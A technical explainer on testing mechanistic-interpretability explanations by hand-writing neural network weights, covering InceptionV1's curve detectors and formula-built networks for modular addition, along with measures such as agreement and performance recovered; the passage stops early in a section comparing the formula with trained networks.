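# Rebuilding a neural network by hand to test an explanation of how it works

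## What it means to rebuild a network from its explanation

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs are mostly right. The finished network may work very well even though the people who trained it cannot explain how. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. It produces explanations, such as that one group of units picks out curved lines in a picture, or that a network adds two numbers by turning them into angles.

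A researcher can test an explanation of how a neural network works by rebuilding all or part of the network by hand. The researcher chooses weights that carry out the computation the explanation describes, then compares the rebuilt network's behaviour with that of the original trained network.

### Neurons, layers and logits

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called its bias. It then puts the total through a simple function and passes on the result, which is called its activation. In a worked example in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the total is −2.0, and an S-shaped function called the sigmoid turns it into about 0.12. Many networks instead use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. With ReLU, the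 neuron in Google's example would pass on 0.

The neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the input, each hidden layer computes its values from the layer before it, and the output layer has one neuron for each possible answer. An answer's score is called its logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest logit. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, so the output is correct whenever the margin is positive.

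Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the output is correct. It doesn't measure how thin the margins are, so training uses a second measure, the loss. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, averaged over the inputs. A probability of 0.99 on the correct answer gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

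### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Anyone who has a trained network's file can read each weight exactly and repeat each step of the calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a strange science because its practitioners know the lowest level of a network completely and still do not understand the network. They borrow a division into three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr. From top to bottom, these are the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the steps that implement the algorithm, which in a neural network are multiplications of weights. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about what the algorithm is and how the weights carry it out.

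Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that the word "mechanistic" comes from causal mechanisms and, in its narrow technical sense, covers only work that finds the causal steps between input and output. They also cite the comparison that gave the field its popular image, a programmer turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison suits rebuilding rather well, because someone who has recovered source code can compile it again and see whether it runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise want explanations detailed enough to be "runnable".

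Explanations need checking because plausible ones are easy to find. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into taking the network apart, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions, and they complain that researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions. One form of validation they list is handcrafting. With a sufficient explanation, researchers should be able to "build replacement parts for the original network". A replacement part may not work as predicted, so the explanation behind it is falsifiable, which is one of the conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). Another condition is that the explanation refer to real entities inside the network, and it is less obvious that a successful replacement shows this.

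### Adding two numbers modulo p

Much of the evidence comes from modular addition, a task small enough to explain completely. Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them and then subtracting p if the total is p or more, as on a clock with p hours. With p = 97, the sum of 90 and 20 is 13. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks on this task (grokking is a delayed, abrupt jump from memorising the training examples to solving new ones). Swaroop used 30% of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

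The network receives each of the two numbers, a and b, as a list of 97 values, all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position. These 194 inputs feed into one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, which feeds into 97 outputs. The network has 74,496 weights, not counting biases. Random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

Because each row contains only one 1, a hidden neuron picks up exactly one weight for a and one for b. Its 97 weights for a are therefore a list of what it receives for each possible value of a, and one can draw that list as a graph. In trained networks the graph tends to be a wave. The simplest wave has the form

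cos(2πkn/p − φ)

where n runs from 0 to p − 1. The frequency k is the number of times the wave repeats over that range, and the phase φ is how far it sits shifted to the side. In the network of 512 neurons in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), every neuron followed this pattern, with weights close to cosine curves that each had a size, a frequency and a phase.

Why should waves help with addition? A number on a clock face is an angle, and adding angles is adding modulo a full turn. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, exploits this. Its first stage turns a and b into sines and cosines. The middle stages combine these, by trigonometric identities familiar from school, into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. The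 last stage gives each candidate answer c a logit made up of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

added up over several frequencies k. By November 2026 the account was familiar enough for *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) to state it in a sentence as prior work, with credit to four earlier papers.

Every such term equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller otherwise, but a single frequency separates the answers badly. With p = 97, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, whichever frequency one picks, so the margin is only 0.002. But the highest-scoring wrong answers differ from one frequency to another. At frequency 1 they are the immediate neighbours of the correct answer, and at frequency 20 they lie 34 places away. Adding the two waves together gives the correct answer a score of 2 and the best wrong answer, 5 places away, a score of 1.93. That margin of 0.07 is more than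 thirty times as wide as the margin from one frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed relied on five frequencies.

### From an explanation to weights

An explanation like this is specific enough for a researcher to calculate the network's weights from it. Suppose that, according to the explanation, a certain hidden neuron's weights for the number a follow a cosine wave of frequency 5 and phase 0. Then its weight for a = 10 is cos(2π × 5 × 10/97), about −0.995, and the other 96 weights follow from the same formula. The researcher fills in the rest of the network in the same way, runs it on the inputs that the original received, and compares its outputs with the original's. For a closer comparison, the researcher also compares the activations.

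To write the weights by hand, a researcher has to choose values that a description in words can leave out, such as the heights of the waves and the biases. An explanation that doesn't specify these values is incomplete, so the researcher has to guess them or copy them from the original network. Swaroop set every height to 1 and every bias to 0. If a rebuilt network fails, the explanation or one of these guesses may be wrong. If it works despite crude guesses, the details they replaced probably mattered little to the task.

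The studies differ most in how much they take from the original, and there are three designs.

In a clean-room rebuild, the researcher works from the explanation and doesn't copy or measure any trained weight value. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the term "cleanroom reimplementation" for curve detectors with hand-set weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these detectors with the curve-detecting neurons of a trained image classifier. The first of Swaroop's two constructions is also a clean-room rebuild, since it takes the form of the waves from the explanation and the phases for a and b from a random number generator. Two networks that start training from different random weights may end up with different phases, and the same clean-room rebuild would have to represent both. Its success therefore supports a claim about a kind of solution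 more than a claim about one particular network.

A parameter-extracted rebuild takes its form from the explanation and its few free numbers from measurements on the original. In the second construction, Swaroop measured four numbers for each hidden neuron (one frequency, and the phases of its weights for a, for b and for the outputs) and discarded the rest. For 256 neurons, that comes to 1,024 measured numbers in place of 74,496 weights. Because the measurements come from one particular network, the same recipe can succeed on one network and fail on another, which makes the test more specific. But the measured numbers also carry information, so a researcher has to check that the rebuild works because of the explanation and not because the extraction procedure supplied the answer by itself.

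In-place replacement swaps one part of the original network for the formula that supposedly describes it and leaves the rest untouched, as Nanda and colleagues did with several components of their transformer. The formula has to work with neighbouring parts that training fitted to the part it replaces, which isn't required when a network is written from scratch. But those neighbouring parts also do most of the computation, so the whole network may score highly even if the formula contributes little. Any fair measure has to subtract what the network could do without the formula.

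### How to measure a match

The easiest comparison is between two accuracies. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note its popularity and its weakness, which is that it boils each network down to one number and hides where the two differ. Agreement looks at the inputs one by one:

agreement = number of inputs on which both networks give the same output / number of inputs

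It counts shared mistakes as well as shared successes, and it needs no list of correct answers. (Klabunde and colleagues define the complement, disagreement.)

Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. If each is right on 90 of 100 inputs and they make the same mistakes on the same ten, they agree on every input. If their mistakes fall on different inputs, exactly one network is right on 20 of the inputs, so they agree on only 80%. Networks whose mistakes were unrelated would agree on roughly 81%. A rebuilt network could therefore match the original's accuracy and agree with it no more often than a network with unrelated mistakes would.

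Accuracy also limits how much two networks can agree or disagree. Two nearly perfect networks must agree on almost every input, so measuring their agreement reveals little beyond their accuracy. This is the case for a task like modular addition, where a well-trained network makes almost no mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues describe a correction that divides disagreement by the error rate of one of the networks, which in the example of the two strangers gives 20%/10% = 2. The correction is undefined if that network makes no errors. When accuracies differ widely, agreement must be low. A rebuilt network with 95% accuracy can agree with an original at 5% on at most 10% of inputs, so it is a bad copy by this measure even though it performs far better. Agreement also depends on which inputs are tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity may merely reflect easy inputs, and that inputs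 unlike the training data tend to reveal differences.

Similar outputs can come from quite different internal activations, so it is useful to compare the activations too. *Assign and Add* (2026) does this for one trained neuron. For every pair of input numbers, it compares the neuron's total input, before the activation function, with the value that a theoretical construction predicts for a wave of frequency 11, and the two plots match almost perfectly. To compare whole layers, a researcher must first decide which neurons correspond, because their numbering is arbitrary. One method in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues pairs each neuron with the one in the other network whose activations correlate with it most strongly, then averages the correlations. A score of 1 means the activations are equivalent, and 0 means they are unrelated.

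Summing the squared differences between two networks' weights is a direct way to compare them, but it can miss a match because networks with different weights can compute the same function. Reordering the hidden neurons, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the outputs, so two copies of one network can be far apart by this measure, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) illustrates. With ReLU neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged; *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives a short derivation. A small distance between weights would therefore be strong evidence that two networks match, but a large distance is only weak evidence that they differ.

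For in-place replacement the usual measure is performance recovered:

performance recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the rebuilt part) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

Scoring a substitute for part of a network takes three runs, as described in *Beyond Redundancy* (2025): one with the original part intact, one with the substitute in place, and one with the part's output set to zero. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a score of 1 means the substitute restores the loss to its original value, and a score of 0 means it does no better than setting the output to zero. Both papers score trained substitutes, but the arithmetic is the same for hand-written ones. The score can fall below 0 if the substitute does more harm than removing the part, or rise above 1 if it improves on the original.

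The same fraction works for accuracy, with the subtractions reversed because higher accuracy is better. Suppose a network's accuracy is 70%, falls to 60% when a researcher removes one part, and rises to 67% when the rebuilt part is put in its place. The rebuilt part restored 7 of the 10 lost points, so the performance recovered is (67 − 60)/(70 − 60), or 70%. Dividing 67 by 70 would give 96%, but that figure includes the 60 points that the network reaches without the rebuilt part.

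The score depends on how the part is removed. Some researchers set its output to zero, and others set it to its average over many inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that scores from the two procedures are not comparable. If using the average lowered the accuracy in the example only to 65%, the same rebuilt part would recover (67 − 65)/(70 − 65), or 40%, of the lost accuracy.

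An explanation's score also depends on how the effect is measured. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains a single attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in a text, in the language model GPT-2 Small. The explanation recovered 82% of the head's effect when measured by the net change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change, which stops cases where the head helps from cancelling cases where it hurts. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first would think the explanation far more complete. Neither figure shows which part of the behaviour the explanation has missed, a limitation that Shi and colleagues note for measures of this type in general.

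### Does it work this way, or could it?

Even when all of these measures are in order, the central question can remain open. For example, a network can add modulo 97 without using waves. It has 9,409 hidden neurons, one for each pair of numbers. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from its own value of a, a weight of 1 from its own value of b, a bias of −1, and a weight of 0 from every other input. When both of its numbers are present, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and ReLU passes it on. Otherwise the total is 0 or −1, and ReLU outputs 0. With each neuron connected to the correct sum by a weight of 1, the network is a lookup table that never makes a mistake.

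Suppose someone proposes this table as the explanation of a trained network that in fact uses waves. The table gives the right answer on every input. If the trained network does too, the two agree perfectly, even though the explanation is false. The error could be detected only by examining the activations or counting the neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. A rebuilt network with the right outputs meets the first standard. How far it can meet the second depends on its design, the measure used, and what rival explanations would have predicted. Each study therefore needs to be checked for whether the match shows that the original network works this way or only that a network could.

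## Curve detectors written without copying trained weights

The clean-room rebuild that made the method known reproduces a set of curve-detecting neurons from InceptionV1. This 2014 image classifier from Google assigns photographs to the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Chris Olah began trying to explain InceptionV1's neurons through their weights in 2018. Olah later led a small team at OpenAI that studied thousands of them, and the online journal Distill published the results in a series of articles called Circuits, starting in March 2020. The team uses "circuit" to mean a group of neurons and the weights that connect them.

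Olah and colleagues announced in the opening essay that they had rebuilt the curve detectors by hand, and *Curve Circuits* presented the result in January 2021. They chose curves partly for tactical reasons. Hardly anyone disputed that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted that single neurons detect ears or faces, and curves fall somewhere in between. The team expected to spend a week on curves but spent months.

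### How the ten neurons respond

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron, with the same weights, to every small patch of the image or of the previous layer's output. Each neuron therefore produces a grid of activations. The ten curve detectors are in mixed3b, the last of the five early layers that the team mapped. Each detector responds to curved lines or boundaries that have a radius of about 60 pixels and face a particular direction, which differs among the ten. The response is slightly stronger if the two sides of the curve have different colours, or if short lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb. The team suggested several possible reasons for the effect of the short lines but did not favour any of them.

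To measure the effect of orientation, the team took photographs that strongly activated one of the neurons and rotated them step by step. Each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its own orientation, and as one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. Photographs aren't labelled with the radius of a curve, and clear curves are rare in them, so the team also drew synthetic curves. It varied their orientation and radius and plotted the response to each combination as a heat map. Some of the drawings raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii. Even a straight edge, effectively a curve of infinite radius, produced some response within a narrow band of orientations. Changing the colour of a drawing or filling in the shape made little difference.

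Other results supported the curve-detector explanation less clearly. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The neuron that the team studied most closely fires at about 11% of positions in ImageNet photographs, mostly weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. When the team weighted each image by how strongly the neuron fired, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found on closer inspection that many of these images did contain faint curves. That may well be right, but there is still some doubt that the neuron detects curves, apart from any question about how its weights do it.

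### From edges to curves

The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small grid of weights that resembles a patch of stripes fading out towards the rim, and it responds to an edge at one angle. In its simplest form, the weight at the point (x, y) is

exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) × cos(2πfx)

where s sets the size of the patch and f is the number of stripes per pixel. Replacing the x inside the cosine with x cos θ + y sin θ turns the stripes by the angle θ.

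Neurons in the second layer add up several Gabor filters with similar angles, including pairs in which dark and light are swapped. These neurons respond to an edge largely regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. The Gabor filters lead to proto-lines, the forerunners of line detectors, and by the third layer about a quarter of the neurons detect lines. The fourth layer contains early curve detectors, and the ten neurons in the fifth layer combine lines and early curves.

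The same rule governs each of these steps. A neuron has positive weights from earlier neurons whose own lines or curves run along the tangent of its shape. For an arch, that means a rising line on the left, a level one at the top and a falling one on the right. Olah and colleagues show the weights from one early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. They form a 5 × 5 grid in which the large positive weights themselves trace out the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. (The grid simplifies the network a little. InceptionV1 performs this step in two stages with a ReLU in between, and the team multiplied the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU weren't there.)

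Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve. A likely reason is that early curve detectors have an "echo", meaning they also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. For example, an early detector might respond with 1 to its own curve and 0.3 to the opposite one. If the later neuron had only a weight of +1 from that detector, it would also respond with 0.3 to the opposite curve. With an added weight of −1 from the early detector for the opposite orientation, the later neuron's own curve gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The opposite curve gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which ReLU turns into 0. The ten neurons in the fifth layer do lack the echo.

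### One description for every angle

A list of all these weights would be very long, but much of it would be repetition. Curve detectors with different orientations have roughly the same weights, rotated by the difference in orientation. This is called equivariance, and it means that an explanation of one detector also covers its rotated copies.

In an idealised case, ten early curve detectors, evenly spaced around the circle, feed ten later ones. Each of the 100 pairs has its own 5 × 5 grid, which makes 2,500 weights. If a grid depends only on the angle between the two neurons, apart from being rotated to fit, then ten grids are enough. A curve is also its own mirror image, so the grid for a neuron 36 degrees to the left is a flipped copy of the grid for one 36 degrees to the right. That leaves six grids, or 150 numbers, about a seventeenth of the original 2,500. The reduction is greater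 for larger families. Two families of thirty would need 16 grids instead of 900, about 56 times fewer.

For the actual curve circuit, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at DeepMind, put the reduction at about fifty times. 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* gives 50,000 parameters (weights and biases) as the size of the largest circuit the researchers had carefully understood. Dividing by fifty leaves the equivalent of about 1,000 numbers to explain, which is still a lot, but a patient person could work through them.

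Later work supports the symmetry. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, fed InceptionV1 each image in 16 rotations, along with mirrored versions, and trained a second network to find patterns in how the mixed3b activations changed. Curve features returned to their starting point only after a 360-degree rotation, while a line feature did so after 180 degrees, as expected from their geometry. The method found these relationships without a person first deciding which neurons belonged to a family.

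### A small program that writes the weights

According to the credits in *Curve Circuits*, Olah built the handwritten network and Cammarata expanded it for the article. They called it an "artificial artificial neural network". It has hundreds of neurons across five layers. Olah says in his slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that a small Python program filled in the weights. Shah says that one author chose the values without looking at the original network.

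The program's small size matters because a large enough lookup table can imitate almost anything, as the table for modular addition showed. A small program has no room for 50,000 separately chosen numbers, so most of the weights must follow from a few rules, such as the tangent rule applied at one angle after another. If those rules were badly wrong, little else in the program could produce a working curve detector.

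In the software industry, "clean-room" usually means that one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and another team writes new code from the specification alone. Here the same person did both jobs. The credits list Olah as the source of the earliest understanding of how InceptionV1 builds its curve neurons and as the builder of the handwritten network. Olah copied no values, but someone who has spent years looking at a network's weights has a good idea of which choices will work. The rebuild therefore shows that Olah understood the curve circuit well enough to write a version of it. It doesn't show whether a stranger could do the same from the published description, which would be a better test of that description.

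### Testing on drawn curves

The team reused its synthetic curves to compare how the handwritten and trained neurons responded. *Curve Circuits* reports that the handwritten neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. A year earlier, Olah and colleagues had written that the handwritten weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors.

According to Shah, the handwritten detectors also lack the original's robustness to colours and textures. This is a large gap, because the trained neurons find curves in photographs of clocks, cups and animals, under any lighting. The team described curve detection in natural images as a hard and arguably unsolved problem for conventional computer vision. It is much easier to draw weights that respond to a clean arc on a plain background.

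The synthetic curves were also a lenient test of what the explanation leaves out. They varied in orientation and radius, the two properties the explained algorithm deals with, while photographs also vary in many other ways, such as in shadows and fur. Klabunde and colleagues' warning about easy inputs applies here, because two sets of neurons can respond alike to drawings and quite differently to photographs. The comparison therefore supports the account of how the trained neurons detect a curve's shape, but it provides little support for any account of how they ignore the rest of the picture.

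### The other six arguments

Olah and colleagues offer the rebuild as the last of seven arguments, and four of the others are about what the neurons respond to. When a computer adjusts an image to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the image fills with curves. The ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most also contain curves. The other two of these four arguments are the tests with drawn curves and rotated photographs.

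These four arguments would hold even if the team had completely misunderstood the weights. The last three are about the weights. The first is that a person can read the curve-detecting algorithm off the trained weights. The second is that the neurons that receive input from the curve detectors respond to shapes containing curves, such as circles and spirals. The third is the rebuild.

Reading the weights and rebuilding them by hand each provide evidence that the other lacks. Someone who reads a trained network's weights may see a sensible pattern and wrongly conclude that it is enough to detect curves. Building a network by hand with that pattern tests the conclusion, because the network either detects curves or doesn't. I expect most sceptics to be more impressed by this test than by the reading, but it can't by itself show that InceptionV1 works the same way. The evidence for that comes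 from finding the same pattern in InceptionV1's trained weights.

This reading of the weights was incomplete. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest that anything besides curves made the neurons fire, but they acknowledged that they did not understand the role of "many smaller weights" and that the neurons might, in rare cases, respond to something else.

A program written from the explanation leaves out weights with no known role, including the small ones. Those small weights may do nothing important, or together they may stop the neurons from responding to textures or help them cope with colour. In the second case, a rebuild without them should do worse on textures and colour, which is where this one falls short. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the small weights are responsible, because the program may simply have left out colour-handling neurons that the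 team understood well. One test would be to set the small weights in InceptionV1 to zero and check whether its curve detectors lose robustness in the same way.

### Curve detectors that the list missed

The team's measurements had shown that at some orientations, none of the ten neurons in the family responded strongly. This was partly because mixed3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and cover some of the gaps.

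A neuron that serves two unrelated functions suggests superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) cites the rewritten curve circuit as a success and describes superposition as the main challenge for the field. Olah warns that until researchers understand superposition, a network could always have behaviour that nobody has accounted for.

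Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same layer with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller-scale network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons, each f(x) measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many patterns at once, so each pattern tends to correspond to one recognisable thing. Gorton trained the autoencoders on 5 billion activations from ImageNet photographs, then tested the resulting features on the same type of synthetic curves the Distill team had used.

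Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that no neuron covered. One double-curve neuron split mainly into three features: a detector for each of its two curves and a leftover double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a fault of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers these cases as examples, without a systematic count.

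The match between features and known neurons independently supports treating the ten as real curve detectors. But some of InceptionV1's curve detection is spread across neurons that the original list left out or put in another category, so a handwritten copy of the ten doesn't include it.

### Were the handwritten neurons ever installed?

A stricter test would replace the trained neurons in InceptionV1 with the handwritten ones and measure how much of the network's performance on real photographs is recovered. Some testimony suggests that this was done. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said of handwritten weights in general that you can "even splice it into a previous network" to replace the part you have understood. Neel Nanda, who later led the study of modular addition in a transformer, wrote that the curve researchers had inserted their handwritten neurons and mostly recovered the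 original performance.

Neither statement includes a score. Nanda's remark is also hard to reconcile with the list of open problems that follows it, which includes how well one can hand-code curve detectors, for instance with colour included, and how much of the original performance one can recover. Olah's slides report an experiment inside the working network, but on different neurons. After the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right. No source establishes how accurate InceptionV1 was on real images with the handwritten curve detectors in place.

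Gorton's findings would complicate the measurement. If other neurons also carry information about curves, silencing the ten may barely reduce the network's performance. Performance recovered would then be a ratio of two small differences, which chance could easily distort. A researcher would have to decide whether to remove only the ten neurons or every curve feature in the layer, and the second option would require rebuilding features that nobody has yet written by hand.

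In the list, Nanda also suggests hand-coding other early-layer circuits and applying causal scrubbing to the claimed curve algorithm. Causal scrubbing replaces activations inside a network with activations from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right. Nanda expected this to be hard for images because the exact contents of a photograph are much harder to control than those of a sentence.

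The questions about colour and recovered performance still seem to have no published answer. Gorton looked for features in the two papers but did not write any weights. This is probably partly because the field moved on. Nanda guessed that extra effort would be better spent on language models, and Gorton noted in 2024 that researchers no longer favoured analysing individual neurons. Researchers do still set weights by hand. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a small handwritten transformer that implements a mechanism the researchers had found by taking another network apart.

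## Modular-addition weights written from a formula

The handwritten curve detectors needed hundreds of neurons, and there is no exact standard for testing them on photographs. Addition modulo p has one right answer for every input, and a clean-room rebuild of a network that does this addition needs only three short formulas. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives these formulas and explains why they work.

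The network has one hidden layer and no biases. It receives a and b in the same form as Swaroop's networks, but each hidden neuron squares its total instead of applying ReLU, which makes the algebra easier. Each neuron has a frequency k and two phases, φa and φb, and its weights are:

- from the number a: cos(2πka/p − φa)
- from the number b: cos(2πkb/p − φb)
- to the candidate answer c: cos(2πkc/p − φa − φb)

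The frequencies cover all the available values, and the two input phases are chosen at random. The output phase must equal the sum of the input phases.

### Why the formula adds

It helps to write A, B and C for the three angles inside the cosines. The neuron's total is cos A + cos B, and squaring it gives

(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B

The last term matters most because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Without the square, every logit would be a function of a plus a function of b, and no such network can get modular addition right on all inputs.

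A school identity turns products of cosines into sums:

cos X cos Y = ½ cos(X − Y) + ½ cos(X + Y)

Applied to all three terms, it gives

1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

The neuron multiplies this activation by its output weight, cos C, and adds the result to the logit of c. Using the identity again on the last term gives

cos(A + B) cos C = ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C)

The phases cancel in A + B − C because A and B contribute −φa − φb, and subtracting C adds φa + φb back. This leaves 2πk(a + b − c)/p, which is why the output phase has to be the sum of the input phases.

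The full product has nine terms, and in the other eight some phase is left over, such as 2φa, φa − φb or 3φa + φb. Since the phases are random, each of these terms is positive as often as it is negative, and over many neurons they average out to zero. On average, then, a neuron of frequency k adds

½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

to the logit of c. Nanda and colleagues found logits made of the same cosines in their transformer, but Gromov's network reaches them with one hidden layer and a square.

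### A worked case with p = 5

Let a = 3 and b = 4, so the correct answer is 2. The table shows cos(2πk(7 − c)/5) for each candidate answer c and each frequency k.

| Answer c | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0 |
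| 4 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 0 |

For the correct answer the angle is always a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer, the five angles are spaced evenly around the circle and their cosines cancel. (Frequencies 3 and 4 repeat frequencies 2 and 1, because the waves coincide at whole numbers.)

The same holds for any p. With p = 97, one or two frequencies left only a small margin, but summing over all 97 values of k gives the correct answer a score of 97 and every other answer a score of 0.

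### Why the network has to be wide

The eight unwanted terms cancel exactly only on average. In a single neuron, they are together larger than the useful term, which has a height of ½. One of them has a height of 1, three have a height of ½ and four have a height of ¼. As neurons are added, the sum of the useful terms grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The unwanted terms vary randomly, so they partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of that number. Narrow networks therefore often give wrong answers, and adding enough neurons fixes this.

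Swaroop measured the effect for p = 97 by building networks of different widths, with 40 sets of random phases for each width. The table gives the average accuracy. For the middle column, Swaroop replaced the cosine input weights with square waves, which take only the values 1 and −1, after finding that shape in trained ReLU networks.

| Hidden neurons | ReLU, cosine inputs | ReLU, square-wave inputs | Squared activations, cosine inputs |
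|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 19.5% |
| 32 | 13.2% | 19.4% | 61.5% |
| 64 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 95.6% |
| 96 | 58.5% | 65.2% | 99.65% |
| 128 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 99.97% |
| 192 | 92.2% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 512 | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |

Gromov had shown by experiment that the formula also works with ReLU but had no proof. Swaroop supplied one, which shows that accuracy becomes perfect as the width grows without limit. With ReLU, a neuron's average contribution to the logit of c is

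(4/(3π²)) cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

This is the same cosine as before, with a height of about 0.135 instead of 0.5.

The noise is smaller too. For the correct answer, one ReLU neuron's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.48, so the signal is 0.28 times the noise. The same calculation for a squared activation gives a standard deviation of 1.03 and a ratio of 0.49. Because the ratio grows with the square root of the width, a ReLU network should need about (0.49/0.28)² ≈ 3 times as many neurons as a squared-activation network to do equally well. The results in the table fit this estimate quite well. ReLU reaches 58.5% with 96 neurons, compared with 61.5% for squaring with 32, and 92.2% with 192 neurons, compared with 95.6% for squaring with 64.

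The ratio also explains why 64 ReLU neurons aren't enough. With 64, the correct logit is on average about 2.2 standard deviations above zero, but it has to exceed the logits of all 96 wrong answers, which are also noisy. If their noise were independent and normally distributed, the highest of them would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. With 256 neurons, the correct logit is on average 4.5 standard deviations above zero.

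The narrowest networks also lack high frequencies, because Swaroop assigned the frequencies in order. A network of 16 neurons contains only frequencies 0 to 15. These slow waves barely separate neighbouring answers, so the answer next to the correct one receives about 85% as much signal.

Random phases are convenient but not necessary. If each input phase is 0, 120 or 240 degrees, and nine neurons of the same frequency cover all nine combinations, all eight unwanted terms cancel exactly. For p = 5, nine such neurons at frequency 1 and nine at frequency 2 make an 18-neuron network that gives the correct answer for every input, with a logit of 9 for the correct answer and −2.25 for every other answer.

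Independent phases for the two inputs give the network a larger margin. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses networks that use the same weights for both inputs, so φa equals φb. The terms containing φa − φb then have no phase and no longer cancel, which produces false peaks at the answers 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. In the example with a = 3 and b = 4, answers 1 and 3 would each score 2.5 and the correct answer 5, so the network would still be right but with half the margin.

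The same paper varied the frequencies and phases in the formula while keeping the width at 128 neurons and p at 23. The loss was about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all frequencies and evenly spread phases, and 1.64 with one frequency. With all frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer the same probability.

### Comparing the formula with trained networks

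This shows only that such weights would work. Swaroop says the constructed networks have "no relation" to the trained ones beyond the wave shape and the phase rule. Gromov trained networks of the same design and compared them with the formula in several ways to argue that training finds the same solution.

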